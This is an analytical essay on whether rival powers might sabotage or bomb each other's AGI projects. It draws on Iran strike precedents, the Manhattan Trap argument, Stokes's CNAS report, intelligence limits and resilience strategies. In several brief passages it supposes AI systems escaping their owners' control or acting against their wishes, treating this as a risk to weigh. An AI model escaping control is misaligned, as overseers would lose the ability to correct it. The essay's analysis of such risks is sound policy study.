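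In a more recent case, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a 12-day campaign in June 2025. The strikes destroyed one of the three uranium enrichment plants then operating and at least badly damaged the others, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025). The Algemeiner's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran's Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel* (2025) reported that American and Israeli intelligence estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program ranged from one or two years to "several". Iranian officials say the damage has stopped all enrichment.

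The Arms Control Association explains in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the strikes. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% that weapons makers prefer and enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Like a developer's saved model weights, the uranium took years of work to produce and is far easier to move than the machines that made it.

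The strikes also left the outside world knowing much less about the programme. Before the strikes, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. By mid-November 2026 Iran still had not let them return to any of the bombed sites. They had also never seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that they had planned to inspect it on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material.

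Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack again, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military action. The Business Times notes that attacks followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. China might draw a similar conclusion about AI inspections. The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend would reassure a government that trusted the inspectors, but a government that had already been attacked might expect the inspectors to help choose the next targets.

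Less than nine months after the June 2025 strikes, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, with the stated aim of preventing it from building a nuclear weapon. The day before the attack, Bloomberg Government's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reported that satellite images showed unexplained work at the enrichment sites. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* reported no major change in the IAEA's assessment after three months of war. However, inspectors could see too little to judge how much damage the new attacks had done.

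Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether it now has a secret weapons programme. The IAEA says only that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, and Iran denies wanting a bomb. The bombing of its plants may have made Iran more secretive and hostile, but it was already both. In November 2024, it defied an IAEA resolution against it by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*.

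Attacks on the nuclear programmes of Iraq and Iran gained the attackers time at first, but also led both countries to hide more of their work. An AI developer would probably find it harder to hide than Iraq's scientists did, at least while training requires huge data centres.

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so Israel and the United States could bomb Iran, assess the results and bomb it again the next year without the risk to their own cities that an attack on China would carry. Iran's retaliation was still serious, and included the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres. These cases are fairly good evidence that an attack can drive a programme into secrecy, but weak evidence about how far a nuclear-armed victim would escalate. The Soviet Union's 1969 threat to attack China, which it never carried out, is a closer precedent for escalation.

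### The Manhattan Trap

A government that supports its own developers is far less likely to provoke violence than one that sabotages its rival's, but the rival could still turn to violence if it believed the developers' work would leave it defenceless. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes this argument to Americans who want a government project to build superintelligence before China does. Corin Katzke works at Convergence Analysis, which researches AI risk, and Gideon Futerman is at Oxford University.

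Katzke and Futerman begin with two beliefs that usually lie behind such proposals. One is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this and will act rationally to survive. If both are true, China must see an American project as a threat to its existence and has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. Katzke and Futerman suggest that being able to use hackers or conventional missiles instead of nuclear weapons could make an attack more likely, because China's leaders might expect to keep the conflict limited.

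The argument concerns superintelligence, not AGI. Katzke and Futerman think a country might benefit from AGI only gradually, as its companies and armed forces learned to use it, and its rivals could keep up in the meantime. A government that expected gradual gains would have much less reason to attack.

They allow three exceptions. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but this is unlikely because the project would need so much power, equipment and staff. Or China might think its chance of winning was good enough to make an attack unnecessary. The race would then have to be very close, leaving the United States no spare time to make its system safe. A close race would therefore give an American project the best protection from attack, but it would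 also increase the risk of an accident.

If China can steal the American project's work, American spending helps it keep up. Preventing the theft would take away China's peaceful way of keeping up and give it more reason to attack. Tight security might also require putting the whole project in a few places, which would make it an easier target. A merger could have the same effect.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build advanced AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This supports their argument only weakly, because no one dies when players start a war in a game.

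One paper describes the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. In its example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one country gets 2 and the other 0. Read in the usual way, the paper's table gives the 2 to the country that holds back, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. For this to be a trust dilemma, the lone racer must get the 2. With that correction, holding back is the better choice for a country that sees more than a one-in-nine chance of its rival doing the same. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be above one half.

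A government might race to build superintelligence even if it believes it could lose control of the result. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence will escape control, and a 20% chance that, if it abstains, China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate the world. If the United States considers all these outcomes equally bad, it will race. But this calculation leaves out war. If racing also brought more than an 11% chance of an equally bad war, the United States would do better to abstain.

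### What subsidies have provoked so far

China has mostly responded to American subsidies with spending of its own, and so far it is not known to have responded with an attack. But not all of that spending was a reaction to American policy. China created its national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the American CHIPS Act, so in that industry the United States was partly matching China.

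The November 2025 order that created the Genesis Mission described it as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, and even that comparison has not led to a known attack. But Beijing can see that the mission is a research programme for scientists, not an attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence.

This record is reassuring about ordinary industrial policy. It is much weaker evidence on whether Katzke and Futerman are right, because they distinguish a race to superintelligence from an effort to stay ahead in technology generally. Their exceptions could also explain the peace, since Beijing may not expect an American superintelligence soon or may believe it can keep up. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if China expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, an attack would damage the research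 China hoped to copy.

In September 2026 the FBI accused Chinese developers of copying American models, not of damaging them, which fits this explanation. Sabotage might have happened without the victim recognising it. But a campaign large enough to delay several American developers by many months would have been difficult to hide, and those developers have kept releasing stronger models.

Matching subsidies also don't show whether the countries are in a trust dilemma or in the prisoner's dilemma that RAND's racing model describes, because in either one a country that sees its rival speed up will speed up too. The difference would appear only if one country stopped and could prove it, which neither government has tried. The other country would then stop too in a trust dilemma but keep going in a prisoner's dilemma.

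A grant for a power line or a chip factory is unlikely to provoke an attack. The risk of an attack would be greater if the US government put the country's leading AI developers into a secret national project, gave the armed forces control of it and spoke of permanent military superiority.

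## Whether leaders would see the stakes and the moment to act

Talk of permanent American superiority would push Beijing towards an attack only if China's leaders believed it. Leaders have reason to attack a rival's AI project if they think its success would be close to irreversible. Otherwise, they could let the rival go first and catch up later. They must also be able to tell when success is near, because attacking years too early risks a war over a project that might have failed anyway, and attacking too late achieves nothing.

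Support for domestic companies requires neither belief, and a president can approve it without knowing what Chinese engineers did last month.

RAND has some evidence that beliefs about AGI affect how aggressively officials would respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after an AGI had been developed. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left. Those who believed that the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players in an exercise don't face the consequences of their advice, and an aggressive response need not be an attack. But the finding is worrying because the officials most eager to act might also be the least willing to wait while others checked the intelligence.

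### Stokes's four phases and five routes to power

Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, examines these choices in *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026. He asks how AGI would affect the rivalry between the United States and China if it were imminent or already existed, and makes no judgement about whether it will arrive.

Stokes divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. The case for sabotage is probably strongest in the second phase, when the danger is close and an attack might still prevent it. But Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if AGI doesn't arrive at one observable moment. A government might then think it was in the second phase when it was still in the first or already in the third.

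He also describes five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI acts against its owner's wishes
- political effects that follow from the other changes

These routes give a rival different reasons to attack. Economic growth would probably take years to turn into military strength, which leaves time to respond, while a new weapon might leave much less. Loss of control could harm the rival's own population, so its government might attack a project for safety reasons even if it doubted that the project would change the balance of power. Some of the political effects could also weaken the country that has AGI. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society,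 partly to keep the United States from losing domestic cohesion.

Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance to either country. The owner would have to use it for specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, which he thinks might sometimes be impossible. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, similarly assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to adopt AGI widely. If they are right, a country that came second by seven months would still have time to recover. Stokes relies on this when he recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal Chinese AGI technology if China gets there first.

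### What Stokes said about bombing

Several news outlets presented the report as a call for war. The headline of TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* attributes that advice to Stokes. The article also states that he considers AGI inevitable, but he only assumes this for the sake of argument.

The nine recommendations in his executive summary include creating diplomatic channels with China, tracking its progress and keeping American technology out of its AI programme. None of them is to bomb anything. The closest is a proposed exercise in which American officials would rehearse intervening against a Chinese AGI project and consider the timing and methods.

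Stokes does discuss attacks as options, including sabotaging the leading country's AGI by sending in agents or by hacking. He suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls missiles and bombs the final option, which "would be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk". According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he also points out that conventional munitions can destroy data centres. He presents these attacks as things a government could do and asks it to think through the consequences beforehand.

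Chinese readers still have some reason for concern. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, compares talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warns that such ideas could become official policy. It notes that Kurt Campbell, who helped found CNAS, later coordinated White House policy on the region. An exercise about when to intervene treats intervention as a serious possibility. But governments also rehearse wars they hope to avoid, and a rehearsal might convince officials that an attack would fail.

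### Progress that satellites cannot see

The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on each country being able to track the other's progress. Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that this is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Satellites can photograph data centres and trade records can reveal some chip purchases, but neither will show a better algorithm, a new model design or a more efficient way to learn from data.

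Gains in efficiency that satellites cannot photograph can matter as much as new buildings. If Chinese engineers learned to get the same results from a quarter of the computation, they would, by the Institute for Progress's figures, gain about six and a half months, enough to close nearly all of the gap with the United States.

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, which its developers credited partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them, although the United States had followed Chinese AI closely for years.

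Governments can misjudge a rival's progress in either direction. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, and American officials wrongly conclude that it is racing ahead. They order sabotage, and China retaliates. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence before Washington can respond.

Without better intelligence, a government can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. Suppose officials review a rival's progress every three months, and at each review there is a 5% chance that the rival is close to a decisive breakthrough (these numbers are invented). They can choose a sensitive warning system or a strict one.

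| | Sensitive system | Strict system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if a breakthrough is close | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a warning if none is close | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that a given warning is correct | 30% | 68% |
| Chance of a false alarm in five years if no breakthrough is ever close | 88% | 18% |

Most warnings from the sensitive system are false alarms because breakthroughs are rare. The strict system gives far fewer false alarms but misses 60% of breakthroughs.

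Whether leaders should act on a warning depends on how bad they think defeat would be. Suppose an attack would certainly stop the rival's project, and leaders consider losing the race five times as bad as the conflict the attack would cause. They should then attack if the warning is more than 20% likely to be correct. They would act on a warning from the sensitive system, even though seven times in ten the rival would not have been close to a breakthrough. If they considered losing only twice as bad as the conflict, the warning would have to be more than 50% likely to be correct, so they would wait. Leaders who believe defeat is irreversible are therefore willing to fight on weaker evidence.

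Arnold gives further reasons to expect poor intelligence. Progress could come too quickly for a rival to detect it in time. Spies would also have to follow many developers, including at least a dozen in the United States, some of which work at several sites. He thinks China has the easier task now because American developers have weak security. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, so American analysts can examine those directly.

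Spying can make a confrontation worse. A spy who learns how advanced a model is may also be able to steal it, so the victim cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. A developer's government also has a reason to spread false information, because a rival is less likely to attack a project that seems to be behind. If the rival discovers the deception, it may overestimate how advanced the project is.

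Leaders might also attack because they fear that the other side is about to. If American officials thought Beijing had mistaken an ordinary American project for a bid for superintelligence, they might strike first to disable China's ability to attack. Each government could reason this way even if neither was close to building superintelligence.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI, when governments can misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. She would shorten that period by developing AGI quickly, with enough openness for rivals to see test results, the scale of training and signs of energy use. She accepts that a country that discloses its progress could be at a disadvantage if its rival hides its own. Brundage thinks speed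 itself is dangerous because it encourages developers to neglect safety and security.

Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. A fast, secret race would shorten the uncertain period but leave officials less time to check whether a warning was false.

### Drawing a line across gradual progress

Even a government with perfect intelligence on its rival wouldn't know when to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and at different times in different fields. In biology, for example, he thinks the systems are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains, and discoveries would still need testing. A government waiting for one clearly intolerable advance might never see it.

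A government could instead choose a red line in advance, but each obvious choice has a weakness. A limit on compute would be fairly easy to monitor, but a company might exceed it to serve ordinary customers. Test results reveal more about what a model can do, but a developer can keep its best model secret. Hendrycks and Khoja are most concerned about AI research that runs without people. This is closer to the danger itself, but it would happen inside a company and probably gradually. If an engineer approves each of an AI system's experiments after a two-second glance, officials could argue for months over whether people are still in charge.

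Stokes recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. Azernews reports that he also wants agencies to work out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. That would at least force officials to discuss their standard of evidence before a crisis.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise red line, and they give the American power grid as an example. But an attacker has to decide to shut down a power grid, whereas a developer could cross an unstated line in AI by continuing its ordinary work. Its government might not realise that the developer had done anything new.

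An unstated threat may also become less believable over time. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has a red line somewhere in the next ten steps of AI progress, with each step equally likely. Suppose also that the rival will certainly attack once a developer crosses that line. The first step then carries a 5% risk of attack. If nine steps pass without one, the chance that the rival has a red line at all falls to about 9%. The developer's government will suspect that the threat was empty, even though the tenth step, with a 9% risk, is more dangerous than the first.

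Escalating one step at a time could keep the threat believable, because each action would reveal something about the limit. An early mistake would also do less damage than a missile strike.

But a milder form of sabotage is also easier to justify on poor evidence. In the earlier example, suppose interrupting the project were certain to work and would do the attacker only a twentieth as much harm as losing the race. The attack would break even if the warning had a one-in-20 chance of being correct, which was already the chance before any warning arrived. A government that believed it had a reliable method with so little downside might therefore use it continually. In practice a small attack would probably cause only a short delay, making it both less tempting and less useful.

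### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

According to RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, American national security circles see AI competition as a sprint to AGI that the first country to get there will win within the next few years. The author thinks these circles are preparing for the wrong race and recommends a long effort to spread AI through the economy. The sprint view is not universal, since several officials in the second Trump administration have rejected the idea that AGI is close.

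Mazarr finds that American officials and the heads of AI companies also tend to assume the United States is ahead and can stay there. Even a government that believes the race can be won has little reason to attack if it expects to win. The danger would come from a surprise, such as the sudden Chinese breakthrough that Stokes considers, which might convince officials who had counted on a comfortable lead that they had only weeks to act.

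What China's leaders believe is less clear. Stokes considers four interpretations of whether China is pursuing AGI and concludes that its approach is a messy mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but it does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think the use and spread of AI matter as much as having the best model. Beijing's decision to discourage purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips fits this view.

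*Red Kraken*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a speech in which Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global AI order. The paper treats the speech as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in AI. But the speech is weak evidence that Xi thinks the first country to build AGI will control the others, because a country could lead by setting standards and supplying cheap models to the rest of the world.

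Mueller suggests another reason Beijing might not panic. China's leaders may doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private American company. Disputes like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic could add to that doubt.

In his IAPS essay, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will come to expect to lose nearly all its power. All of this makes his estimate look rather high, but he was predicting what Chinese leaders would believe later, and their present calm doesn't rule out a change of view. Foreign analysts also rely heavily on speeches, published plans and conversations with experts, which may reveal little about what a few leaders would decide in a crisis.

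Advisers could easily give leaders conflicting advice. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and Kreps thinks full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. A president who believed Brundage might demand plans for immediate action, while one who believed Kreps could leave the problem to a successor.

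James Fearon thinks reaching AGI first would give a country less of an advantage than many people fear. Even with AGI, a country could not realistically test an attack meant to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, so its leaders could not count on it working. He therefore sees less reason for extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI first.

### The talks of 2026

Direct talks could correct some of these misunderstandings. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Trump said the discussion had covered guardrails. Stokes thinks the meeting improved the prospects for diplomacy, and he wants the possible emergence of AGI on the agenda.

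A communication channel between the two governments would be useful even if they hadn't agreed to any limits. If American analysts noticed a sudden purchase of chips, officials could ask about it before deciding what to do. They would still have to judge whether the answer was honest, and a government close to a breakthrough would have a strong reason to lie.

An enforceable treaty looked much further away. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an arms control agreement that June and described the race between the two countries as barely controlled, restrained only by money and physical limits.

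Verification is one of the main obstacles. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that military and civilian AI are often so similar that inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading countries and companies form a cartel to make military systems easier to tell apart from civilian ones, for example through separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. This could reduce false alarms about weapons, but it would help less with the danger Hendrycks and Khoja describe, because an AI system that designs better AI doesn't have to be military.

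### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published by RAND in April 2026, doesn't require leaders to predict when AGI will arrive or how much power it will bring. It aims to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave its leaders as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals had less to gain from attacking it. The United States would also develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give its rivals, so that a rival's advance was less likely to lead to aggression. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. A government that knows it can survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack on an uncertain warning.

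Mazarr recommends a similar approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. Besides promises of restraint, it includes close intelligence on Chinese AI and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. He also wants the whole of society to be more resilient, with stronger cyber defences, protection for essential services and plans for working when systems fail. He expects the first serious dangers to include terrorists using AI to make a pathogen and AI systems escaping control. Attacking China's data centres would do little about many of these threats.

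Resilience also makes mistakes less harmful. If AGI turns out to be decades away, better cyber defences will still have protected hospitals and banks, whereas a government that had bombed a foreign data centre could not undo the attack.

Rideout would fail if the people who most fear superintelligence are right. Spare data centres would not protect the United States from a rival that could disable its nuclear forces, or from an AI that had escaped its owner's control. Leaders who were certain that a rival was about to gain irreversible power would therefore find the strategy inadequate. But to justify that certainty, they would need far better intelligence than Washington had about DeepSeek in January 2025.
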